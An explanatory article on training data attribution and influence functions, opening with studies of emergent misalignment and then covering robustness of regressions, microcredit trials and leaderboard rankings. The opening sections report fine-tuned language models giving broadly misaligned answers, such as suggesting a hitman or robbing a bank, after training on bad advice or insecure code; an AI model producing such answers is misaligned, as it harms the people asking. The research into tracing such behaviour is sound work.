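# Tracing harmful model behaviour to training data with perturbation sensitivity

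## What does it mean to trace a behaviour to training data?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. The idea comes from statistics, where people fitting regression lines wanted to know how far a single unusual observation could shift the line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces current methods back to that work. Large language models have given the idea a new use, because when a model starts to produce harmful answers, its developer wants to know which training texts are responsible.

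In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, for example, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) further trained OLMo 3 7B, an openly released language model, on 5,900 exchanges in which an assistant gives somebody bad career advice. In one, a paralegal who wants to move into software is told to learn COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. In another, a person returning to work after three years is told to explain the gap as undercover service for an intelligence agency. The researchers then asked the model 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil, what to do about an unwanted husband, and what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model classified about 45% of the answers as misaligned, compared with fewer than 5% before the extra training.

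Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original example in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The figure was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the training text had asked for it, for example for teaching. The effect of a training example therefore cannot depend on its harmful content alone.

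The career advice comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), for which GPT-4o wrote questions in eight fields, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the correct answers did no damage. When a user asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first. Researchers planted all of this data on purpose, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* concerns a harmful behaviour that arose unplanned during the later training of the OLMo 2 models.

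A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its parameters are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the parameters by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The loss measures how bad the predictions are; for one token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The gradient of the loss is its slope with respect to every parameter, and training uses it to adjust the parameters in many small steps that reduce the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specific dataset. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by freezing the pretrained parameters and training only a small addition to each weight matrix, built as the product of two narrow matrices. Paulo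 and colleagues used LoRA with matrices 32 columns wide.

### The question as a counterfactual

"Which examples did it?" is really a question about a model that nobody has trained. What would this model do had its developer trained it without these examples? Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on predicting the effect of deleting data, write the question down with four symbols:

- w is a list of data weights, one for each training example. The weight multiplies the example's loss during training, so 1 keeps the example, 0 removes it and 0.5 makes it count half.
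- A is the learning algorithm. It takes the weights and returns a trained model, A(w). Everything about training other than the weights sits inside A, including the learning rate and, in fine-tuning, the pretrained model from which the run starts.
- φ is the behaviour measure, which takes a trained model and returns a single number.
- f(w) = φ(A(w)) joins the two steps, going straight from the data weights to the behaviour.

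The actual training run has every weight at 1. Removing a set of examples means setting their weights to 0, and the true effect of the removal is the resulting change in f. In the career-advice case, the developer already knows two values of f. With all 5,900 weights at 1, f is about 45%. With all of them at 0, the starting model is not fine-tuned, and f is under 5%. The dataset as a whole is plainly responsible, but the developer doesn't know the value of f for the weightings in between.

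Ilyas and Engstrom define an attribution method as an explicit function that approximates f and is quick to compute. Under this definition, an attribution is a prediction that retraining can prove wrong.

The answer always depends on A. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which concerns models for tables of data, treats the removal effect as a causal effect under a given training algorithm rather than a fixed property of the example. The same piece of career advice may matter a lot to one model and hardly at all to another. Pretraining texts are harder to account for. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) start from a leading account of the phenomenon, in which fine-tuning amplifies internal representations of villainous characters that the model acquired in pretraining. If that is right, the career advice amplified representations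 that came from other texts. But a list of 5,900 weights has no entry for those texts, so f cannot assign them any share of the behaviour. To do that, w would have to cover the pretraining corpus and A would have to be the whole pretraining run.

Chance matters too. Training involves random starting values and a random order of examples, and the same data can produce noticeably different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂(w) accordingly:

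E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

Here E is the average over training randomness. A better method can shrink the first term on the right. The second term is the variation in f between training runs, which no knowledge of the data can reduce. Fixing the starting values and the data order removes this variation and makes the question about one particular model. Another option is to predict the average over many runs. A developer investigating a model that has already misbehaved will probably want the first approach, whereas one deciding what to leave out of the next training run needs the average.

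### Turning a behaviour into a number

The discussion above takes φ as given, but turning "misaligned" into a number requires deciding which answers count. Wang and colleagues counted malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a wish for more power alone. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes the procedure behind the 20% figure. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, answers below 30 count as misaligned, and incoherent answers are excluded. Paulo and colleagues used a different judge, a scale from 0 to 9 with a cut-off at 3, and a longer list of questions, so their 45% does not measure the same quantity as the earlier 20%.

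The share of misaligned answers is the measure closest to what a developer cares about, but it discards severity, since an answer just under the cut-off counts the same as a far worse one. It is also noisy. Paulo and colleagues collected ten answers to each of the 44 questions, and a percentage based on 440 answers has a sampling error of about two points. If the 5,900 examples contributed equally to the 40-point rise, each would account for less than a hundredth of a point. Detecting the effect of one example would require hundreds of millions of answers.

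Measuring a log-probability avoids the need to sample answers. In an example from the same supplement, a user has had enough of her husband, and the reply begins by suggesting that she hire somebody. The next word is either "therapist" or "hitman", and the measure is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "hitman". This measure needs no judge and can detect changes too small to alter any sampled answer. However, φ now describes only one sentence that the researchers wrote, which the model might never produce unprompted, and it misses harmful advice that is worded differently.

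There is also a technical drawback. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient of a word's log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, so the gradient approaches zero as the model becomes certain. This is harmless for a single word, because the factor shrinks every training example's score by the same proportion. But when φ adds up many words, the ones the model was unsure of dominate the total, and the ones it was confident of contribute little.

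In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead use a score computed inside the model as φ. A trait such as sycophancy can appear in many different answers, and they argue that attribution based on a single test answer favours training examples that merely share its wording. At a chosen layer, the model represents its input as a long list of numbers, a. Researchers find a direction v in that space associated with the trait, and φ is the inner product of v and a. This comes closer to the general trait, but it measures an internal state that users don't see. If v only accompanies harmful answers and does not help to produce them, the attribution will not explain those answers. Researchers can test this by pushing the model's internal state along v and checking what it writes. Vetter and colleagues did this with individual features and raised misalignment in healthy models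 to as much as 62%, which is good evidence that those particular features are involved.

Most attribution methods also require φ to be differentiable, meaning it has a slope with respect to the parameters. The measured share of misaligned answers has no useful slope, because sampling picks one definite word at a time and the cut-off turns each score into a yes or a no. A tiny change in the parameters therefore either leaves the count unchanged or makes it jump.

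Paulo and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute. They sampled ten answers to each question from the misaligned model, had the judge score them, and subtracted the average score for that question. They then used these centred scores as weights on the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities. In outline, with the sign chosen so that higher means worse:

φ(θ) = Σ (average score for the question − score of the answer) × log p(answer | question; θ)

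The sum runs over all the sampled answers, and θ stands for the parameters. Answers worse than average for their question raise φ and better ones lower it, while features all ten share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel. The slope of this expression estimates how the model's expected score would change, which is close to the original question but not identical. The expression no longer has a cut-off, and a question whose ten answers were all equally bad contributes nothing, however bad they were. The estimate also applies only to the current model, which produced these answers, because the model would give different ones after a large change in the data.

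### Resemblance, harmful appearance and influence

A developer looking for the source of a bad answer in the training data may search for texts that resemble the answer, texts that a reader would find harmful, or texts that changed the model. These searches can return completely different texts, and only the last one concerns f(w).

Searching for text that resembles the output is by far the quickest method. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that takes about 4.5 seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's response and its entire training data, which contains trillions of tokens. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this general approach corroborative attribution. Whether a source matches an output doesn't depend on which model wrote the output. Contributive attribution, however, depends on how training on the source changed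 the model. Resemblance is an especially poor guide in cases of emergent misalignment. If a model trained on career advice gives a dangerous reply about burning oil, nothing in that advice will closely resemble the reply.

Yu and colleagues built a test that separates influence from resemblance. They fine-tuned a model on made-up functions, one of which always returned the same made-up value, and then asked for that value in a phrasing absent from the training documents about it. They also mixed distractors into the training data. These texts copied the phrasing of the question but described a different function, so they could not have taught the answer. TRAK, a method meant to estimate influence, found almost none of the true sources once the distractors were present. BM25, a search-engine formula that scores shared words, did well throughout because each function had a unique name. Shared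 wording is evidence when the cause and the output have a rare word in common, but a method designed to measure influence can still give texts high scores for resemblance. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry, that a text may score highly for a feature that merely tends to occur alongside the one under study.

Judging examples by how harmful they look fails for a different reason. WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe requests and responses, labels every one of the bad-advice examples unsafe. This is in a sense correct, but it doesn't help choose among them, and Paulo and colleagues could raise or lower the misalignment rate by removing different fifths of the same data. One of the ten examples with the lowest estimated influence sends an experienced business analyst to a beginners' Excel class, which is fairly mild bad advice.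 One of the ten with the highest tells a marketer that courses are pointless and that posting at random will do. A language model's ratings of the examples for wrongness and overconfidence tracked influence only moderately, so the blatancy of the advice seems to be only part of the difference.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of the misaligned features and retrieved stories of villains and domination, which both look harmful and resemble the behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, although fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. This result does not rule out that the stories shaped the features during pretraining. Settling that would require removing the stories before pretraining, which is a different intervention from adding them during fine-tuning.

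### Why nobody can simply retrain

The most direct way to compute f(w), the quantity of interest, is to leave out some training examples, retrain the model and measure the result. Researchers judge every estimate against this measurement. Retraining works for measuring the effect of one chosen set of examples, but not for finding which set to choose.

Leaving out each of the 5,900 career-advice examples in turn would take 5,900 fine-tuning runs. Paulo and colleagues repeated each of their removal experiments 12 times to average out chance, which would bring the total here to 70,800 runs. Even if a run took only ten minutes, one machine would need about 16 months. These runs would measure only the effects of single examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate ones. Testing every group would take far more runs,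 since there are 17 million pairs, and the number of ways to choose a fifth of the data has well over a thousand digits.

The approach is too slow even for models that are quick to train. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, give the example of a linear regression on about 16,500 data points from a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households). Suppose an economist wants to know whether dropping 0.1 per cent of the data, or 16 points, could overturn the conclusion. There are about 1.4 × 10^54 ways to choose the 16 points. If each regression took one second, running them all would take more than 10^46 years.

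Huang and colleagues report that an earlier team found such a set, 15 households whose removal gives the trial a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. The team let the data weights vary continuously, rather than trying the combinations, and computed how fast the result changes as each weight moves slightly away from 1. This rate is called the influence score.

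## How does a small reweighting of the data reveal which points carry a result?

The influence score comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) treated an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data and took its first derivative. This derivative, the influence curve, gives the rate at which the estimate changes as a little weight moves onto a given value. The curve for a median levels off, but the curve for an average is a straight line that rises without limit, so a single observation that is extreme enough can shift the average by any amount.

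A related idea grew out of the jackknife, which measures uncertainty by deleting each observation in turn and recomputing the estimate. The infinitesimal jackknife, from a 1972 report by Jaeckel, changes an observation's weight very slightly instead of deleting it, so it needs derivatives rather than repeated fits. Statisticians working on regression used similar derivatives to find suspicious observations. Cook (1986) remarked that Hampel's curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for this purpose, because it refers to the unknown distribution behind the data.

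Machine learning researchers made little use of these methods until *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to image classifiers. Some of the classic statistical work used 24 observations and ten parameters, whereas one of Koh and Liang's models had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits.

### From one data weight to the behaviour

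The derivation needs an idealised learning algorithm. Write Lₙ(θ) for the loss on example n, and suppose that training always finds the parameters θ̂(w) that minimise the weighted total

w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_N L_N(θ).

Suppose also that this total is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Linear regression normally satisfies both assumptions, but neural networks do not, which is a separate difficulty.

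1. **The condition for a minimum.** At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, so Σ wₙ∇Lₙ(θ̂(w)) = 0, where ∇ denotes the gradient. This equation holds whatever the weights are.

2. **Change one weight.** Let the weight of example k move slightly away from 1. The left-hand side stays at zero, so its derivative with respect to w_k is zero too. The weight has a direct effect, because it multiplies ∇L_k, and an indirect one, because it shifts θ̂ and with it every other gradient. Adding the two gives ∇L_k(θ̂) + H · ∂θ̂/∂w_k = 0. Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It measures the curvature of the bowl in each direction.

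3. **Solve for the parameters.** Rearranging gives ∂θ̂/∂w_k = −H⁻¹∇L_k(θ̂).

4. **Apply the chain rule.** The behaviour φ depends on the weights through the parameters, so its rate of change is the gradient of φ times the rate of change of the parameters:

ψ_k = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_k(θ̂)

This is the influence score of example k, ψ_k. Removing the example changes its weight by −1, so the first-order estimate of the effect on the behaviour is −ψ_k. For a set of examples, the estimate is minus the sum of their scores.

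The gradient ∇L_k represents example k's pull on the parameters. At the minimum these pulls cancel across the dataset, so the scores of all the examples add up to zero. An example that the model already predicts perfectly exerts no pull and has a score of zero. H⁻¹ converts the pull into a movement of the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss curves gently and small where it curves sharply, because there the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. ∇φ measures how much that movement changes the behaviour in question.

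Koh and Liang showed that the middle factor, H⁻¹, is necessary. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed scores for one test image of a 7. Every training 7 appeared to help the model classify the test image correctly when H⁻¹ was left out, but including it showed that many were harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

These calculations use only the model the developer already has. An analyst can solve for H⁻¹∇φ(θ̂) once and multiply the result by each example's gradient, so each additional training example requires one gradient and one multiplication instead of a retraining. Koh and Liang tested the 500 digits with the largest scores by removing each in turn and retraining, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

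Koh and Liang also introduced a fault into training data and traced it. They deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten from records of about 20,000 diabetic patients. Three of the four remaining children had returned to hospital, and a model trained on these records made wrong predictions for many children. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking children. When Koh and Liang computed influence scores for a child the model had got wrong, the four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

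The estimate makes two linear approximations. The first assumes that the fitted parameters θ̂(w) change at a constant rate as a data weight falls from 1 to 0. The second assumes that φ, which maps parameters to behaviour, has the same slope everywhere. Either approximation can be inaccurate even when the other is accurate. The Hessian captures the curvature of the loss at the fitted parameters, but the estimate still leaves out the curvature of f, which maps weights to behaviour.

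### Five points worked by hand

Fitting the line y = θx by least squares to four points at (1, −1) and one point at (4, 8) gives a slope of θ = Σxy / Σx² = 28/20 = 1.4. The four identical points alone would give −1, and the fifth alone would give 2.

The behaviour here is the slope itself, φ(θ) = θ, and the loss is half the squared error. The Hessian is then Σx² = 20, and the influence score of a point is x(y − θ̂x)/20. The line passes through 5.6 at x = 4, so the fifth point lies 2.4 above it and has a score of 4 × 2.4 / 20 = 0.48. Each of the other points lies 2.4 below the line and has a score of −0.12. The five scores add up to zero, as expected.

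The first-order estimate is therefore that removing the fifth point lowers the slope from 1.4 to 0.92. Refitting gives −1. In this example the whole path between the two fits has a formula, because with weight w on the fifth point the slope is (−4 + 32w)/(4 + 16w):

| Weight on the fifth point | Slope after refitting | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
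| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.92 |

The estimate is very accurate for a small reweighting. As the weight falls further, the slope drops faster and faster, and at weight 0 its rate of change is 12, or 25 times the rate at weight 1. The slope speeds up because the fifth point supplies 16 of the 20 units of curvature in the Hessian, and that share shrinks with the point's weight. The formula divides by the full 20, but removing the point leaves only 4. Dividing by 4 gives the true drop of 2.4 instead of the predicted 0.48.

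A point's leverage, h, is the share of the curvature it supplies, here 16/20 = 0.8. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) restates a result, known since the 1970s, that in linear regression the true effect of removing one point is the first-order estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − h). With h = 0.8, the factor is 5. Each of the other four points has a leverage of 0.05, so the estimated rise from removing one of them, 0.12, is close to the true rise of 0.126. The estimate understates the effect of removing any point with positive leverage, and the error is largest for the points that dominate the fit.

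All of the error here comes from the step between weights and parameters, because the behaviour is the parameter itself. If the behaviour were θ², the step from parameters to behaviour would also fail. Even with the correct new slope of −1, extending the tangent of θ² from θ = 1.4 gives 1.96 − 2.8 × 2.4 = −4.76, although θ² cannot be negative and its true value is 1.

### Searching for the most influential set

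Koh and Liang's scores answer questions about single examples, and they left the effect of larger groups, such as all the patients from one hospital, as an open problem. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, turned the scores into a search for groups. They ask how much a result could change if an analyst dropped at most a fraction α of the data, choosing the worst possible points. The exact answer is the Maximum Influence Perturbation, and the points that produce it are the most influential set. Their estimate of it, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, takes four steps:

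1. Compute the influence score of every point.
2. Sort the points by score.
3. Take the αN points whose removal should push the result furthest in the chosen direction, leaving out any that would push it back, and add up their predicted effects.
4. Delete these points and refit the model once.

Sorting the points by score is enough because a first-order estimate treats the effect of deleting a group as the sum of the effects of deleting each member. The best group of 15 is therefore the 15 points with the best individual scores, so there is no need to search through every possible group. This shortcut depends on ignoring how the deleted points interact.

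The choice of φ determines which conclusion the search tries to overturn. To flip the sign of a positive coefficient, the analyst looks for points whose removal lowers it. To make it statistically insignificant, the analyst lowers the bottom end of its 95% confidence interval, which is the coefficient minus 1.96 standard errors. To get a significant result of the opposite sign, the analyst lowers the top end. In the last two cases, the standard error depends on which points remain, so the data weights affect φ directly as well as through the parameters, and the chain rule has an extra term.

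### How good is the approximation?

Broderick and colleagues prove two bounds that hold for every removal of at most a fraction α of the data, provided α is small enough. The error of the first-order estimate is at most C₁α, and the true change in the result is at most C₂√α, where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the dataset and the model. As α decreases, the bound on the error shrinks much faster than the bound on the change. When α is 1%, for example, √α is 10%. Because both bounds are upper limits, they do not guarantee that the error is a small part of the change in any given case.

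The proof extends a theorem from Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*. Its conditions are as follows:

- The gradient of each example's loss varies smoothly with the parameters.
- The Hessian stays invertible, by a fixed margin, throughout the region of parameters under consideration.
- The squared gradients and second derivatives have bounded averages over the dataset. Individual points may still be extreme.
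- The second derivatives change only gradually near the fitted parameters.
- The behaviour φ has derivatives that also change gradually.

Deleting a fraction α of the data can shift the average gradient by at most a constant times √α, and the parameters move roughly in proportion to that shift. The error of a linear approximation to a smooth function is proportional to the square of how far the parameters move, so here it is at most roughly a constant times α.

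In the five-point regression, the theorem of Giordano and colleagues can apply only if the deleted points supply no more than half of the total curvature. The fifth point supplies 80%, so the theorem gives no guarantee about removing it. The guarantee is better when a fixed number of points is deleted from a growing dataset, because the worst-case error then shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

Broderick and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds help little in practice, because the constants are too loose and the theorem may require α to be below 1/N, which means deleting less than one point. The bounds explain why the method tends to work for small removals, but an analyst cannot use them to certify a particular result. However, the approximation was very good in a simulated regression with 5,000 points when less than 2.5% of the data was removed, and refitting nearly always produced the predicted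 change in the published economic studies they reanalysed.

### Noise, shape and the standard error

A reader might expect the standard error to give warning of a result that depends on a few points. Broderick and colleagues explain why it does not by splitting the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation into two factors:

largest predicted change = noise × shape

The noise is √(N Σψₙ²), which measures the typical size of the influence scores, scaled so that it approaches a constant as the dataset grows. The shape is what remains after dividing by the noise. It depends on α and the distribution of the scores, and it cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)). For α = 1%, this maximum is 0.0995, normally distributed scores give 0.0266, and the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution gives 0.0022. Extreme observations therefore make the shape smaller, and they increase sensitivity only by raising the noise.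 Broderick and colleagues regard the shape as fairly stable from one problem to another, although the normal and Cauchy values differ by a factor of 12.

Call the change that would overturn the conclusion the signal. The approximation finds a way to overturn it when

signal / noise ≤ shape.

The ordinary standard error uses the same noise but divides it by √N. A 95% confidence interval therefore reaches the point where the conclusion fails when

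signal / noise ≤ 1.96 / √N.

As data accumulate, the right-hand side of this second condition goes to zero, but the shape does not. With a million observations and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.02, the estimate is 20 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would consider beyond doubt. But if the scores are roughly normal, dropping the worst 1% of the data reverses the estimate's sign, because 0.02 is below 0.0266.

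The two measures differ because chance errors largely cancel, while adversarially chosen deletions all push the estimate the same way. A standard error describes only how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another drawn from the same population. In the example with a million observations, deleting a random 1% would typically move the estimate by about 0.0001 times the noise, less than a two-hundredth of how far deleting the worst 1% can move it.

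This sensitivity also arises in simulated regressions where the model is correct and there are no outliers, as long as the signal is weak relative to the noise. A finding of "no significant effect" is especially sensitive, because overturning it requires moving the estimate by no more than about two standard errors in one direction or four in the other. Standard errors shrink as N grows, so in a large enough dataset, some fixed small fraction of the points will always be enough to overturn the finding.

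An experiment in Oregon that assigned places in the Medicaid health insurance programme by lottery shows the contrast in real data. The estimated effect of having the insurance was a 9.9 percentage point increase in the share of people who did not describe their health as poor, with a standard error of 1.8. The estimate is more than five standard errors from zero, yet dropping 155 people, 0.66% of the sample, makes it slightly negative. Dropping 219, still under 1%, makes it negative and statistically significant.

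Other results are much more robust. In a trial of cash transfers in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues had to remove 697 observations, or 6.6%, to reverse the estimated effect on poor households' consumption in the last period studied. For their better-off neighbours, who received no transfers, removing three households made the effect in that period insignificant. The original researchers had already discarded the highest consumption figures among these neighbours, so trimming outliers had not made the result robust.

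### Fifteen households in Mexico

Broderick, Giordano and Meager found the 15 households among the 16,561 in the microcredit trial. Their analysis compares the average business profit of households offered greater access to credit with that of the rest. The estimated effect is a loss of 4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88, which makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Giordano, Meager and Broderick (2022) said in a talk, also called *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, that the estimate would support disinvesting in microcredit.

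Computing all the influence scores took a fraction of a second. According to the scores, removing one household would raise the estimate by 4.95 dollars, just enough to make it positive. When Broderick and colleagues deleted that household and refitted, the estimate became a gain of 0.40 dollars. The prediction was almost exact because the household had very little leverage. In a comparison of two averages, a point's leverage is one divided by the size of its group, and each group contained thousands of households.

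The household has little leverage, but it matters so much because its profit or loss is far from the average. Removing it shifts the difference between the two groups' averages by roughly the household's distance from its own group's average, divided by the size of that group. If the two groups were about equal in size, a shift of 4.95 dollars means that the household reported a profit or loss some 40,000 dollars a fortnight away from its group's average. The household also accounts for most of the uncertainty, because the squared standard error is approximately the sum of the squared influence scores, and 4.95² is about 70% of 5.88². Without the household, the standard error falls from 5.88 to 3.19.

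Removing the 15 households, 0.09% of the sample, turns the estimate into a significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55. Removing 14 households chosen for the opposite purpose produces a significant loss of 10.96 dollars. The trial's conclusion about microcredit can therefore depend on about one household in a thousand. Six other microcredit trials gave similar though mostly less extreme results, and larger samples did not make the results more robust. The Mexican trial was the largest of the seven and the most sensitive, while the Mongolian trial, with about 1,000 households, was among the hardest to reverse.

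An influence score identifies the points that a conclusion depends on, but it doesn't show whether those points are faulty. The 15 households may have answered truthfully, and removing them might not improve the analysis. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding results that fail the test. They recommend treating such results as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, since a slightly different sample could easily have lacked those households.

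### Two votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A user submits a prompt, two models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method of Broderick and colleagues to 57,477 of these votes from when GPT-4 ranked first.

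The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Fitting the scores to the votes is a form of logistic regression, so the derivation above applies, with the gap between two models' scores as φ. To test the top rank, the procedure compares the leader with each rival in turn, starting with the closest. For each pair, it computes every vote's influence on the gap, deletes the most influential votes, refits all the scores and checks whether the order has changed. The deleted votes may involve any models, not only the two in the pair. On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, checking first place and the top five took under three minutes on a personal computer.

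Deleting two votes, about 0.003% of the total, changed the leader from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost those votes to two far weaker models, Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Such votes have a large effect because a vote's gradient is proportional to the difference between the actual outcome and the predicted probability. That difference is nearly at its maximum when a strong model unexpectedly loses, and almost zero when it wins as expected. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

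Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other leaderboards and, for comparison, on basketball and tennis results:

| Dataset | Judged by | Deletions that change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
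| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The figure for Chatbot Arena is less alarming than it first appears, because the two leaders were successive previews of the same model. Their scores were nearly equal, so the signal, in the sense used above, was tiny. The result shows that the votes could not separate these two models, not that two votes could lift a mediocre model to the top. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also ranks only six models, and a wider gap between its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, would also make its ranking sturdier.

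Huang and colleagues showed the two votes to GPT-5.1, which judged both to be atypical of what users would prefer. They could check this because the method returns a short list of specific records to read, which is a practical advantage over a standard error or a general warning about noise.

### What a failed search leaves open

If refitting without a set of points overturns a result, the result is sensitive to removing those points, however the analyst found them. Influence scores are only used to choose which points to remove. Once the refit has confirmed the change, errors in the scores no longer matter, because the worst possible removal of the same size must be at least as damaging. The size of the set is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number of points that would overturn the result. In the Mexican data, removing fifteen households is enough to produce a statistically significant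 result of the opposite sign, and a better search might find a smaller set.

A search that finds nothing proves much less. In the five-point regression, the first-order estimates are that removing the fifth point leaves a slope of 0.92 and that removing any other point raises the slope. An analyst who relied on these estimates alone would conclude that no deletion can make the slope negative, and the slope's standard error of 0.54 would add to the false confidence. Yet deleting the fifth point gives a slope of −1. The scores here rank the right point first and are wrong only about the size of its effect, so the final refit exposes the mistake.

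Refitting cannot correct the selection when the scores pick the wrong points. This happened to Broderick and colleagues in a more elaborate model that pooled all seven microcredit trials. They tried to lower its estimate of how much the effect of credit on losses varies between countries by deleting the 177 observations, 0.5% of the data, that the scores selected. The linear approximation predicted that the estimate would fall from −2.3 to −4.1 on a logarithmic scale, but it rose to −0.2 when they refitted the model. The estimated variation was already close to zero, its lowest possible value, and linear approximations tend to fail near such a boundary. The refit showed that the prediction was wrong, but not whether deleting a different 177 observations would have lowered the estimate.

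When the scores suggest that no amount of deletion can produce a given change, Broderick and colleagues take this to mean that no small set can, because the approximation would have found one. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene-expression data, adds that a conclusion overturned only by very many deletions is not a concern anyway. Both arguments assume that the approximation is accurate for small sets, but it can fail there too, for instance through masking, in which one influential point hides another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* by Huang and colleagues studies such failures. The leaderboard results call for the same caution. A refit confirmed every reported change of rank, so those changes are certain, but the robustness of MT-bench to deletions of 1% means only that the search found no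 set of that size that changed the ranking.

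## When does the first-order estimate miss the responsible points?

In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang and colleagues investigated how easily a search can select the wrong points in ordinary least-squares regression. In each test, they checked whether deleting at most 1% of the data could change the sign of one coefficient. The data they used could arise by accident, for instance through a typing error or a small group of people who differ from the rest. Earlier examples of failure mostly involved data arranged by an adversary or the removal of a larger share of the data.

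Huang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, both of which require that a small set of points capable of changing the sign exists. A *failure without re-run* occurs when the method predicts that there is no such set. A *failure with re-run* occurs when the analyst deletes the points the method selected, refits the regression and finds the same sign as before. The failure with re-run is more serious, because most analysts can easily refit a regression once. Overestimating the sensitivity does not count as a failure, since a refit corrects it. Missing the smallest set does not count either, because an analyst who learns that three points out of 10,000 can overturn a result will be about as worried as if it were two.

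Huang and colleagues compared seven methods. The first-order search of Broderick and colleagues ranks points by influence score and adds the scores up. Additive One-Exact also adds up separate effects, but it uses the true effect of removing each point, which in linear regression requires only correcting the influence score by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage. Each of these has a greedy counterpart that removes one point at a time. The other three work only for linear regression. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) introduced NetApprox, which tries many candidate sets of coefficients and calculates the least data that must be removed to reach each one. FH-Gurobi, from *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023), runs the search with a commercial optimisation program. A second version, with a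 "warm start", begins from the solution to an easier problem that allows fractional data weights. Huang and colleagues left out methods that prove no small set exists, such as the one in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024), because these do not identify any points to delete.

### One distant point

The simplest test has 1,000 points scattered around the line y = −x, with x-values mostly between −2 and 2, and one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). That distant point changes the fitted slope from −1 to almost exactly 1.

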